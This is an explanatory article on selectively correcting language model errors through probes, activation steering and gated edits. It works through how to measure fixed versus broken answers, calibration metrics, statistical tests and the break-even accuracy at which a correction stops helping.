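# Selective correction of language model errors: fixing wrong answers without disturbing correct ones

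## What does it mean to correct a model's errors selectively?

Large language models answer questions by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of their answers are wrong, and they often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Selective correction means fixing the wrong answers, or lowering the model's confidence in them, without changing the correct ones. The methods covered here mostly edit a model's internal computation while it runs.

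Suppose a user asks a model for the capitals of Canada and Australia. The model answers "Ottawa" and "Sydney", and assigns each answer a probability of 0.90. Ottawa is correct, but the capital of Australia is Canberra. A good intervention would leave the first answer and its probability unchanged. It would change the second answer to "Canberra", or keep "Sydney" but lower its probability enough that a careful reader would look the answer up. Both answers are fluent and have the same probability, so the intervention needs further evidence about which one is wrong.

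### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes their computation as a running sum. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. The numbers at one layer for one token are the model's activations at that point.

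A layer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and a small feed-forward network. The heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, so the position where the answer begins can use the word "Australia" from the question. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Because each head adds its own contribution to the sum, a researcher can alter one head without altering the others.

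After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

On a multiple-choice question the model's answer is the option with the highest probability.

Researchers read activations with probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained on stored activations and a label for each, such as whether the answer was true. Li, Patel and colleagues trained one probe for every attention head of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For many heads, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. The probe for the best head reached 83.3%.

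A probe doesn't change the model's behaviour. To change it, researchers use steering, which adds a vector to the activations: $h' = h + \lambda v$, where $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) explain in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* that one common choice of $v$ is the difference between the average activations on examples with some property and on examples without it. Another kind of edit multiplies a head's output by a number, where 0 switches the head off and 1 leaves it unchanged.

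Either kind of edit can be fixed or gated. A fixed edit makes the same change on every input, so it acts on "Ottawa" and "Sydney" alike. A gated edit acts only when a detector, usually a probe, signals a likely error. But the probe can miss the error and leave "Sydney" untouched, or raise a false alarm and expose "Ottawa" to an edit it did not need.

### Replacing the answer or lowering the confidence

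Turning "Sydney" into "Canberra" is the more ambitious aim. Hedström and colleagues try to reduce the error on a question, which they define as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option. This means moving probability towards the right answer, which works only if something in the model already favours that answer. Li, Patel and colleagues offer some evidence that this is often so. On TruthfulQA they found a gap of about 40 points between the accuracy of their probes and the accuracy of the answers that LLaMA-7B generated, and they took it as a sign that the middle layers hold information that never reaches the output. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since judging whether a supplied answer is true is easier than producing one. And a signal that an answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one, since with four options it still leaves three candidates.

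Lowering a model's confidence in a wrong answer is a less demanding aim than correcting the answer. The answer stays "Sydney", accuracy does not change, and the benefit depends on what the reader does with the warning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, keep the two aims strictly separate. In their experiments, a model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then "yes" or "no" in a field that records whether it is confident. They intervene only after the answer is complete, partly because an edit during the reasoning could derail it.

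The word "confidence", however, covers two measurements. Answer probability comes from the model's output distribution, while stated confidence is what the model writes about its own answer, such as "yes" or "90%". Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Their five main models, all small and open, answered between 16% and 29% correctly. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above answer probability. On easier tests, the calibration of the two measures differed much less and in no consistent direction, so the large gap is specific to hard questions and small models.

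The divergence may arise partly because models compute stated confidence at a different point from the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token. A linear decoder at that position explained only about 20% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated, compared with about 75% just after the answer. The earlier position also had no causal role in producing stated confidence. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question in a separate step, after generating the answer. If that is right, an edit can change stated confidence without changing the answer.

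The two aims are harder to separate when confidence is measured by answer probability, because the same distribution determines both the model's choice and its confidence in that choice. An edit that lowers the leading option's probability enough will change the answer. Answer probability also depends on the prompt used to measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed across five open models and four question sets and varied only the text before it. The answers' average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. A report that an edit "reduced confidence" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the confidence measure and the prompt.

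### Four groups of answers

Crossing correct and wrong with confident and unconfident gives four groups, and an intervention on confidence should treat them differently.

| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Protect: keep the answer and the confidence | Leave alone, or raise the confidence |
| Wrong | Target: replace the answer or lower the confidence | Leave the confidence low; a better answer would still help |

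Confident wrong answers do the damage, because nothing in the output shows the reader that they are wrong. A model is useful because of its confident correct answers, which are also the first ones a clumsy correction harms.

Whether an answer counts as confident depends on how confidence is measured. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the model's stated "yes" or "no". Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, use answer probability and call an answer confident at 0.5 or above. The two measures can classify the same answer differently, as when a model writes "yes" after choosing an option to which it gave a probability of 0.4. The groups can also be very uneven in size. Qwen3-4B, one of the two models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested, wrote "yes" on 97.5% of the validation problems. The unconfident column of the table is then nearly empty, and the task is almost entirely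 to tell wrong answers from correct ones among those marked "yes".

Sorting answers into these groups requires an answer key, which is available during an experiment but not in deployment. Ren and colleagues use the groups only to choose which attention heads to switch off, then switch off the same heads on every question, so their edit is fixed. A gated edit has to estimate whether each new answer belongs to the target group.

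### Why a uniform adjustment cannot be selective

Temperature scaling, the standard remedy for overconfidence, is a simple example of why selective correction is difficult. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which divides all the logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax. A value of $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and as $T$ grows without limit, the probability of each of the $K$ options approaches $1/K$. Engineers choose the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the known answers to a set of questions, then apply it to every question, whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

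Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write the same operation in terms of probabilities: raise each one to the power $1/T$, then rescale so that they sum to 1. With two options and $T = 2$ this means taking square roots. A confidence of 0.90 becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.90}}{\sqrt{0.90} + \sqrt{0.10}} = \frac{0.949}{0.949 + 0.316} = 0.75$$

The odds have dropped from 9:1 to 3:1. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so if Ottawa and Sydney each had a single alternative, both probabilities would drop from 0.90 to 0.75.

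Lowering confidence on every answer can still count as a success by the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions with 90% confidence and gets 75 right. Its ECE is 15 points. Setting $T = 2$ lowers its confidence to 75% and its ECE to zero. But the 25 wrong answers still have the same confidence as the 75 correct ones, and each correct answer has lost 15 points of confidence that it needed to be distinguishable from the wrong ones. A user who acts on any answer above 80% confidence would have accepted all 100 before the adjustment and would accept none after it.

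With more than two options, the reduction in confidence depends on how the other options share the remaining probability, but still not on whether the answer is correct. At $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.60 falls to 0.55 if one other option holds all the remaining probability, and to 0.41 if three others share it equally. Temperature scaling also cannot replace a wrong answer, because dividing the logits by a positive constant keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes the chosen answer.

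The argument applies beyond temperature to any rule whose only input is the confidence figure. Such a rule must treat two answers with the same confidence the same way, and in practice the figures for correct and incorrect answers overlap heavily. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear separation between models' confidence in their correct answers and in their incorrect ones. For one cluster of incorrect answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

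A selective method needs more information about the particular case. It can use that information while adjusting only the output. For example, Mattei and Loureiro mention extensions of temperature scaling in which a neural network chooses a different temperature for each input. Fixed internal edits are harder to classify than temperature scaling. Adding the same vector to every input's activations is a uniform rule, but its effect on later layers varies because the activations differ between inputs. The same vector could change the answer "Sydney" and leave "Ottawa" unchanged, but this would have to be tested experimentally.

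### How the framing developed

Guo and colleagues studied calibration over a whole set of predictions, and temperature scaling improved it very well with a single constant. On one image classifier, a 110-layer network tested on 100 categories, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. They considered it an advantage that the method left the predictions themselves unchanged.

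In 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues tried to change a model's answers by intervening inside the model. They selected the attention heads whose probes best separated true from false statements, 48 of them in LLaMA-7B, and shifted each head's output in the "truthful" direction. The shift was the same for every question, so it could be written permanently into the model's parameters. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the shift raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. As the shift was made stronger, LLaMA-7B's combined score first rose and then fell, and the model more often replied "I have no comment", which is always truthful but rarely useful. They recommended tuning the strength by trial and error, according to how much a user wants to avoid false answers.

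In 2025, Hedström and colleagues argued that any single steering strength is too weak for some inputs (understeering) and needlessly strong for others (oversteering). Their method, MERA, steers only where a probe's estimate of the error exceeds a threshold.

Li, Zhang and colleagues made the problem explicit in 2026, when they described correcting overconfidence as a "selective control problem". They observed that lowering confidence enough to suppress confident errors also lowers it for answers where it was justified. Their method rescales attention heads only when a probe flags a confident error, and they have tested it in the narrow setting of mathematics problems with a yes-or-no confidence field. Researchers have not settled on a method. Later the same year, Ren and colleagues also aimed to protect correct answers, but they used a fixed edit with no gate to decide when it applies.

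## How are gains on wrong answers measured apart from harm to correct ones?

To test whether an edit is selective, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without the edit and check both sets of answers against the answer key. Each question then falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right only with the edit, or right only without it.

| | Correct with the edit | Wrong with the edit |
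|---|---|---|
| Correct without it | Kept | Broken |
| Wrong without it | Fixed | Still wrong |

Hedström and colleagues publish tables of this kind for their steering experiments. They count a broken answer as oversteering and an answer that stays wrong as understeering. An answer may stay wrong because the model lacks the knowledge, even though the term "understeering" implies that stronger steering would have fixed it. The "still wrong" cell can also contain answers that changed. On a question with four options, an edit may swap one wrong answer for another, which disturbs the model without changing its accuracy.

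Two rates summarize the table:

$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{fixed} + \text{still wrong}} \qquad \text{damage rate} = \frac{\text{broken}}{\text{broken} + \text{kept}}$$

The correction rate is the share of originally wrong answers that become correct. It excludes originally correct answers because they can't improve. The damage rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a researcher tries a cautious edit and an aggressive one.

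| | Cautious edit | Aggressive edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 | 10 |
| Broken | 0 | 8 |
| Correct afterwards | 92 | 92 |
| Correction rate | 2/10 = 20% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Damage rate | 0/90 = 0% | 8/90 = 8.9% |

Both edits produce the same net accuracy, but the aggressive one fixed every error and broke eight answers that users could previously rely on. Which edit is preferable depends on how much harm an error does, and net accuracy can't be used to compare them on that basis.

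The same table works for stated confidence, except that the answer stays fixed and the model's confidence in it changes from "yes" to "no". Li, Zhang and colleagues define the correction rate as the share of wrong answers initially marked "yes" that change to "no", and the damage rate as the same share for correct answers. Neither rate covers answers marked "no" from the start, but Qwen3-4B gave very few of those.

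Correction and damage rates are informative only as a pair from the same experiment. The abstract of Li, Zhang and colleagues' paper gives a correction rate of 82.2% and a damage rate of 5.1% in one sentence, but the figures belong to different versions of the method. The version that edits only the last token before the "yes" or "no" had the 82.2% correction rate and a damage rate of 10.8%. The 5.1% comes from a version that edits several earlier tokens together.

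A change also counts only if it flips the answer between "yes" and "no". Li, Zhang and colleagues subtract the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" and treat a positive gap as "yes". An edit that reduced the gap on a correct "yes" from 3 to 0.1 would lower the probability of "yes" from 95% to 52% without adding to the damage rate. Their training objective discourages such edits with a penalty when the gap on a correct answer falls below 70% of its original size.

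### Rates within a group and rates over all answers

Some researchers divide by all questions instead. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, study a model that repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own solutions to mathematics problems. Their recovery rate is the share of all questions that go from wrong to right in one round of rewriting, and their regression rate is the share that go from right to wrong. These rates have the advantage that recovery minus regression equals the change in accuracy. If $A$ is the accuracy without the edit, $c$ the correction rate and $d$ the damage rate, then

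$$\text{change in accuracy} = \underbrace{(1-A)\,c}_{\text{recovery}} - \underbrace{A\,d}_{\text{regression}}$$

For the aggressive edit, recovery is 10% and regression is 8%, so the gain is two points. The 8% is close to the damage rate of 8.9% only because most answers were correct before the edit. On a harder test where the model gets 20% right, a regression rate of 8% would mean the edit broke 40% of the correct answers.

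Other fields faced the same measurement problem before steering research did. A new version of a classifier can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Engineers call each such case a negative flip, and usually divide the number of negative flips by the total number of test cases, as Bilal and colleagues do with regressions. Research on weight editing, which permanently changes a model's parameters to correct a particular fact, has a related requirement, called locality, that answers to unrelated questions should stay the same. Tests of locality often compare the edited model's answers with its earlier answers rather than with an answer key, so a switch from one wrong answer to another can count against the edit even though it would not affect the damage rate.

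The choice of denominator can change a conclusion. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, tested whether giving a model a stored record of an earlier web page visit changes its answer to a question. They paired some records with questions whose answers the records contained, and paired the same records with random questions. A record hurt the model when a correct answer became wrong. The harm looks very different under three denominators:

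| Harmed cases as a share of | Record contains the answer | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Cases whose outcome changed | 2 of 52 (3.8%) | 26 of 108 (24.1%) |
| All cases | 2 of 139 (1.4%) | 26 of 872 (3.0%) |
| Cases correct without the record | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 26 of 179 (14.5%) |

Judged by changed outcomes, records seem about six times as harmful on random questions as on questions whose answers they contain, but most of the difference disappears when the comparison includes only questions the model answered correctly without the record. The model answered 20.5% of the random questions correctly without the record, but only 11.5% of those in the first column, whose answers were in the records, so the first column had fewer correct answers to damage. For the same reason, an edit will look harmless if it is tested mainly on questions the model already gets wrong.

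Counting whether something ever did harm creates a similar problem, because more tests give it more chances to do harm. Yang and colleagues looked for records that helped with one question and hurt on another. They found none among 35 records paired with questions the records could answer, and 17 among 60 paired with random questions. But records in the first group were tested on an average of 2.3 questions each, compared with 14.5 in the second. When the researchers reduced the number of random questions to match, 63% of their samples also contained no such record. A claim that an edit harmed none of the tasks in a small test should raise the same doubt.

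The share of wrong answers an edit fixes and the share of correct answers it breaks are better suited to comparing tests of different difficulty, but both can vary with the test. On a hard test, errors may be harder to fix and correct answers may be easier to break. A report of these rates therefore needs to include the unedited model's accuracy and the number of answers in each group.

Measured gains and harms also depend on whether one counts individual attempts or final answers. Bilal and colleagues run eight separate attempts at each problem and take a majority vote. They find that rewriting sometimes does more harm than good to individual attempts, while the accuracy of the vote still rises. On one geometry problem, five of the eight attempts ended with the correct angle of 28 degrees. Another attempt was right after the second and third rounds and wrong after the fourth, but the vote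 remained correct. If users see only the vote, damage to a single attempt matters only when it changes the result of the vote.

These regression and recovery rates also compare each round with the one before it. A question whose answer becomes wrong in one round and correct again in the next adds one regression and one recovery, although its final answer matches the original. To measure the damage done by the whole procedure, a researcher has to compare the answers from the last round with those from before any rewriting.

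### A score relative to the room for change

Hedström and colleagues wanted to compare steering methods across tasks on which models start from very different accuracies. They considered a raw difference in accuracy misleading for this purpose. Drawing on 2023 work by Burns and colleagues on weak-to-strong generalization, they defined the Steering Performance Impact (SPI). With $A$ as accuracy before steering and $A'$ as accuracy after it,

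$$\text{SPI} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{A' - A}{1 - A} & \text{if } A' > A \\[2ex] \dfrac{A' - A}{A} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula divides a gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the starting accuracy, and divides a loss by the starting accuracy. A score of 1 means that steering made every answer correct, and −1 means that it left none correct.

Because the formula starts from net accuracy, both edits in the worked example score +0.20. The cautious edit's score equals its correction rate, as it does for any edit that breaks no correct answers. The aggressive edit has a correction rate of 100%, so its score doesn't show how much it repaired or how much it broke.

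SPI ranges symmetrically from −1 to 1, but equal changes in accuracy rarely get scores of equal size. From a starting accuracy of 90%, a rise of two points scores +0.20 and a fall of two points scores about −0.02. If two tasks start at 90% and one rises by two points while the other falls by two, average accuracy does not change, but average SPI is about +0.09. The second task would have to fall by 18 points for average SPI to be zero. Below 50%, the imbalance reverses. From 10%, a two-point rise scores about +0.02 and a two-point fall scores −0.20.

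In the paper's tests, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, classified the sentiment of 250 financial texts with 90.0% accuracy. MERA increased the number of correct answers by four, for an SPI of +0.16, while one fixed steering vector reduced it by 25, for an SPI of −0.11. The average of the two scores is positive, even though the two interventions together produced a net loss of 21 correct answers. On a spam-detection test, the base version of the same model got only 21 of 250 answers right under one way of reading its output. Adding "Think before you answer" to the prompt reduced that number to zero, for an SPI of −1.00.

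Hedström and colleagues average SPI over models and tasks in their overview. Unsteered accuracy was above 50% in only 6 of their 60 combinations of model, task and way of reading the answer, so the score usually magnifies losses more than gains. This makes a method that occasionally breaks answers look worse than its drop in accuracy would suggest. The bias would favour such a method on a set of easy tasks. Averages of SPI are hard to interpret without the starting accuracies and the counts of fixed and broken answers.

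### What calibration measures leave out

Correction and damage rates depend on a cutoff between confident and unconfident answers. Researchers also report measures that use the full confidence value, including expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. AUROC here is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half.

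In the earlier example, 75 of 100 answers were correct, and temperature scaling lowered the confidence in every answer from 90% to 75%. Suppose a selective edit instead leaves confidence in the correct answers at 90% and lowers confidence in the wrong ones to 30%.

| | Confidence, correct answers | Confidence, wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 90% | 90% | 15 points | 0.21 | 50% |
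| Uniform adjustment | 75% | 75% | 0 points | 0.19 | 50% |
| Selective edit | 90% | 30% | 15 points | 0.03 | 100% |

The uniform adjustment has a perfect ECE, while the selective edit does not improve ECE at all, even though it completely separates correct answers from wrong ones. After the selective edit, the correct answers are 10 points less confident than their 100% accuracy would justify, and the wrong ones are 30 points too confident. Weighted by group size, these gaps average 15 points. ECE does not measure whether confidence helps a reader tell correct answers from wrong ones.

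AUROC measures that separation but not the level of confidence. If every confidence were divided by ten after the selective edit, AUROC would stay at 100% even though confidence in the correct answers would fall to 9%. The Brier score depends on both separation and level, so it would worsen from 0.03 to 0.62. But it is a single average, so it cannot show which answers were harmed. In the table, the uniform adjustment improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19 while lowering confidence in every correct answer by 15 points.

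Computing ECE separately for correct and wrong answers does not solve the problem. In a group that contains only correct answers, accuracy is 1 at every level of confidence, so

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \text{mean confidence}, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{wrong}} = \text{mean confidence}$$

An edit that lowers confidence on every answer must therefore worsen ECE on the correct answers and improve it on the wrong ones. After the uniform adjustment, the model has an ECE of 0 overall, 25 points on correct answers and 75 points on wrong answers. The separate figures are useful, but they only measure each group's mean confidence, and reporting them as calibration can confuse readers. AUROC can't be computed for either group alone because the calculation requires both correct and wrong answers.

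AUROC is also harder to interpret when an edit changes answers, because the edit then changes which answers count as correct. If an edit fixes the errors about which the model was least confident, only the more confident errors remain, and AUROC can fall even though the model has improved. Li, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because their edit leaves the answers unchanged.

### Reruns, paired tests and intervals

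Language models often choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so rerunning an unedited model can fix some answers and break others. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 20. It gets about 90 right in a typical run. If a researcher runs it again, about five of the ten wrong answers become right, and about five of the 90 right answers become wrong. The apparent correction rate is 50% and the apparent damage rate is 5.6%. Researchers should therefore compare an edit's rates with those of an unedited rerun, rather than with zero.

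Always choosing the most probable token removes the deliberate randomness, but some variation can remain. Yang and colleagues used this setting and found that repeated requests agreed on all 1,157 of their main cases within a session. When they resent 1,124 identical requests a day later, the score changed on 82 of them (7.3%), so they compared only runs from the same session. One known cause of such changes is that a server's low-level calculations can vary with the batch of requests it is processing.

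A rerun does not show what an arbitrary disturbance of similar size would have done. Yang and colleagues found that moving a stored record within the prompt, without changing its content, changed 10% of the outcomes. They did not test replacing the record with irrelevant text of equal length, so they used random questions to estimate an upper bound on the effect of disturbance alone. For an edit to activations, a natural control would be a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vector fixes as many answers, the gain cannot be attributed to the chosen direction.

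The model answered the same questions before and after each edit, so the analysis should use a paired test. McNemar's test, a standard choice for right-or-wrong outcomes, uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If an edit has no effect on accuracy, a changed outcome is as likely to be a fix as a breakage. The cautious edit had two fixes and no breakages, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven half the time ($p = 0.50$). The aggressive edit had ten fixes and eight breakages ($p = 0.81$). Neither result is good evidence of a gain in accuracy.

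With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, the cautious edit would have 20 fixes and no breakages, which chance would almost never produce ($p \approx 0.000002$). The aggressive edit would have 100 fixes and 80 breakages, and $p$ would still be about 0.16. Both would raise accuracy from 90% to 92%, but the aggressive edit's extra changes in both directions make its net gain harder to distinguish from noise.

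Comparing two sets of results case by case can reveal a difference that analysing them separately hides. Yang and colleagues gave two models the same 275 combinations of record and question. The average gain from the records was 0.22 for one model and 0.32 for the other, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1. The 95% intervals for these gains overlapped, but the case-by-case comparison showed a difference of 0.10, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.17.

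McNemar's test only compares the number of fixes with the number of breakages, so it does not establish that the damage is small. The damage rate needs its own confidence interval. The Wilson interval, which works well for small counts, runs from 0% to about 4% for the cautious edit's zero breakages in 90 correct answers, so some harm is still possible. For the aggressive edit's eight breakages, it runs from about 5% to 17%. Correction rates can be even less certain when the model makes few errors. The cautious edit's two fixes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%.

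Small groups can make it impossible to draw any conclusion about harm. Yang and colleagues had just 16 cases in which the model was already right and the record contained the answer. They estimated a harm rate of 12.5%, with an interval from 3.5% to 36.0%, and calculated that their test could detect excess harm only if the true rate was at least 44%. They therefore report only that they did not detect excess harm.

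These intervals also assume that the cases are independent. Questions about the same document or written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 of them carry less information than 100 unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues therefore resampled whole records, each with all of its questions, which changed the interval for harm in those 16 cases to 0%–31.2%. They never count repeated runs as additional cases. Reruns measure how much a model varies on a given question, but more questions are needed to test whether an edit will work on new ones.

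## When does a correction do more good than harm?

Whether an edit raises or lowers accuracy depends on its correction rate, its damage rate and how accurate the model was to begin with. A gated edit can only change answers that its detector flags, so each rate is the chance of a flag multiplied by the chance that the edit then changes the outcome. With $A$ again the accuracy without the edit, define:

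- $t$, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags
- $f$, the share of correct answers that it flags
- $e$, the chance that the edit fixes a flagged wrong answer
- $b$, the chance that it breaks a flagged correct answer

The correction rate is then $te$ and the damage rate is $fb$, and the earlier formula becomes

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)\,te - A\,fb$$

Suppose $t = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$, $e = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$. The table shows the results of applying the same detector and edit to two models, each answering 1,000 questions.

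| | Model with 60% accuracy | Model with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 400 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 320 | 40 |
| Fixed | 96 | 12 |
| Correct answers | 600 | 950 |
| Correct answers flagged | 60 | 95 |
| Broken | 12 | 19 |
| Change in accuracy | +8.4 points | −0.7 points |

The more accurate model has one-eighth as many errors to fix as the weaker one, and over 50% more correct answers that editing could spoil. Only 30% of its flagged answers are wrong, compared with 84% for the weaker model. With these values of $e$ and $b$, editing does more good than harm only if more than 40% of the flagged answers are wrong.

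Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

$$A^* = \frac{te}{te + fb} = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.02} \approx 92\%$$

The edit does net harm when the model's accuracy is above 92%. Without the detector, the edit would be fixed and act on every answer, so $t = f = 1$, and with the same $e$ and $b$ its break-even accuracy would be only 60%.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, derive the same formula for self-revision, in which a model reconsiders its own answer when its confidence is low. They turn it into a requirement on the detector:

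$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{A}{1-A} \cdot \frac{b}{e}$$

The detector in the example flags wrong answers at eight times the rate of correct ones. For correction to do more good than harm, this ratio must be above 1 for the weaker model and above 12.7 for the stronger one.

### Why accurate models are harder to improve

Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that the factor $A/(1-A)$ rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95% accuracy, an edit that breaks more than one in 19 correct answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

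Most of the measurements come from self-revision, which works through a prompt rather than through the activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, followed 29 open models through one round of revision on up to three tests. Two of the results make a useful pair because the correction rates are equal:

| | Accuracy before | Correction rate | Damage rate | Change in accuracy |
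|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

Revision changed the smaller model's correct answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but it still made the smaller model much more accurate, because that model had so few correct answers to begin with. Across all the models Zhang tested on BoolQ, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases.

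Some of the smaller model's gain may not come from better reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B usually scores far above 17.4% on GSM8K, and Chen and colleagues show that formatting problems can make a starting score misleadingly low. If the grading program cannot extract an answer from the model's first response, it marks the response wrong, and a second response in a readable format then looks like a correction. In the 12 comparisons where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers did.

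A perfect detector would remove the harm, but the gain would still be limited. With $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, accuracy rises by $(1-A)e$, which in the worked example is 12 points for the weaker model and 1.5 for the stronger. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment close to this limit, in which researchers told five models whether their first answer to a four-option question was right. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary self-reflection. Ruling out the wrong first answer and guessing at random among the other three would fix a third of the errors on average.

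Errors may become harder to fix as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that strong models no longer make the shallow mistakes that are easy to repair. Errors may become easier to detect, however. Chen and colleagues found better signals for detecting errors in their larger models, but those models had almost nothing to gain from correction. Their smallest models had errors to fix but poor signals for finding them. Only one of the study's model and task combinations looked even marginally suitable for gating.

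If the two rates stay constant, repeating the same correction moves accuracy towards the break-even value $A^*$ from either side. In the worked example, a model at 60% would rise towards 92%, and a model at 95% would fall towards it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports nearly constant rates over several rounds of revision for Llama3-8B-Instruct, so assuming constant rates is sometimes a reasonable approximation.

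### The same arithmetic for stated confidence

Suppose an edit changes a stated "yes" to "no". Let $A$ be the share of confident answers that are correct, and let $c$ and $d$ again be the correction and damage rates. If removing confidence from a wrong answer does as much good as removing it from a correct answer does harm, the edit breaks even at $A^* = c/(c+d)$. Li, Zhang and colleagues published three pairs of rates that show this trade-off.

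| | Correction rate | Damage rate | Break-even | Net benefit at 70% correct | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 82.2% | 10.8% | 88% | +171 | +78 | −15 |
| Qwen3-4B, earlier tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% | 93% | +154 | +86 | +17 |
| Gemma3-4B, last token | 52.5% | 11.6% | 82% | +76 | +12 | −52 |

Only the two rates were measured. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming the rates stay the same for other mixes of correct and wrong answers. Net benefit is the number of wrong answers that lose their "yes" minus the number of correct answers that lose theirs, per 1,000 confident answers.

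For Qwen3-4B, the gentler edit has a greater net benefit than the stronger one when more than about 77% of confident answers are correct. The model was probably close to that point in the experiment. It marked nearly every answer "yes" and had an ECE of 21.9 points, so if its probability of "yes" was usually near 1, about 78% of those answers were correct. The two edits would then have had almost the same net benefit, even though their correction rates differed by 19 points.

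Reitich tested whether such rates hold on new samples. Mistral, an open model, solved arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, first alone and then with a worked solution from another model, Llama 3.2. Reitich estimated the correction and damage rates on two samples and used them to predict accuracy on a third. When the third sample had the same mix of levels, the predictions were off by 0.8 points on average. Reweighting it to a single level raised the average error to 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced this only to 3.8 points.

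Damage can vary even more between subjects. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), self-correction turned correct answers into wrong ones at a rate of at most 2.1% on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and up to 13.25% on two much harder tests. The break-even figures in the table above are therefore a weak guide to anything other than mathematics problems like those Li, Zhang and colleagues used.

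### Unequal costs and the detector's threshold

A confident wrong drug dose can cost far more than an unnecessary "no", which only makes a pharmacist look the dose up. In a trivia game the doubt may be the costlier mistake, since a wrong answer does little harm and every check interrupts play. Let $k$ be the benefit of removing confidence from a wrong answer divided by the cost of removing it from a correct one. The break-even point becomes

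$$A^* = \frac{kc}{kc + d}$$

For Qwen3-4B with the last-token edit, $k = 5$ moves it from 88% to 97%, and $k = 1/5$ moves it to 60%.

Costs should also change which answers the detector flags. Suppose the detector gives the probability $q$ that a particular answer is wrong, and that the edit always removes confidence when it acts. Acting is worthwhile when $qk > 1 - q$, or

$$q > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

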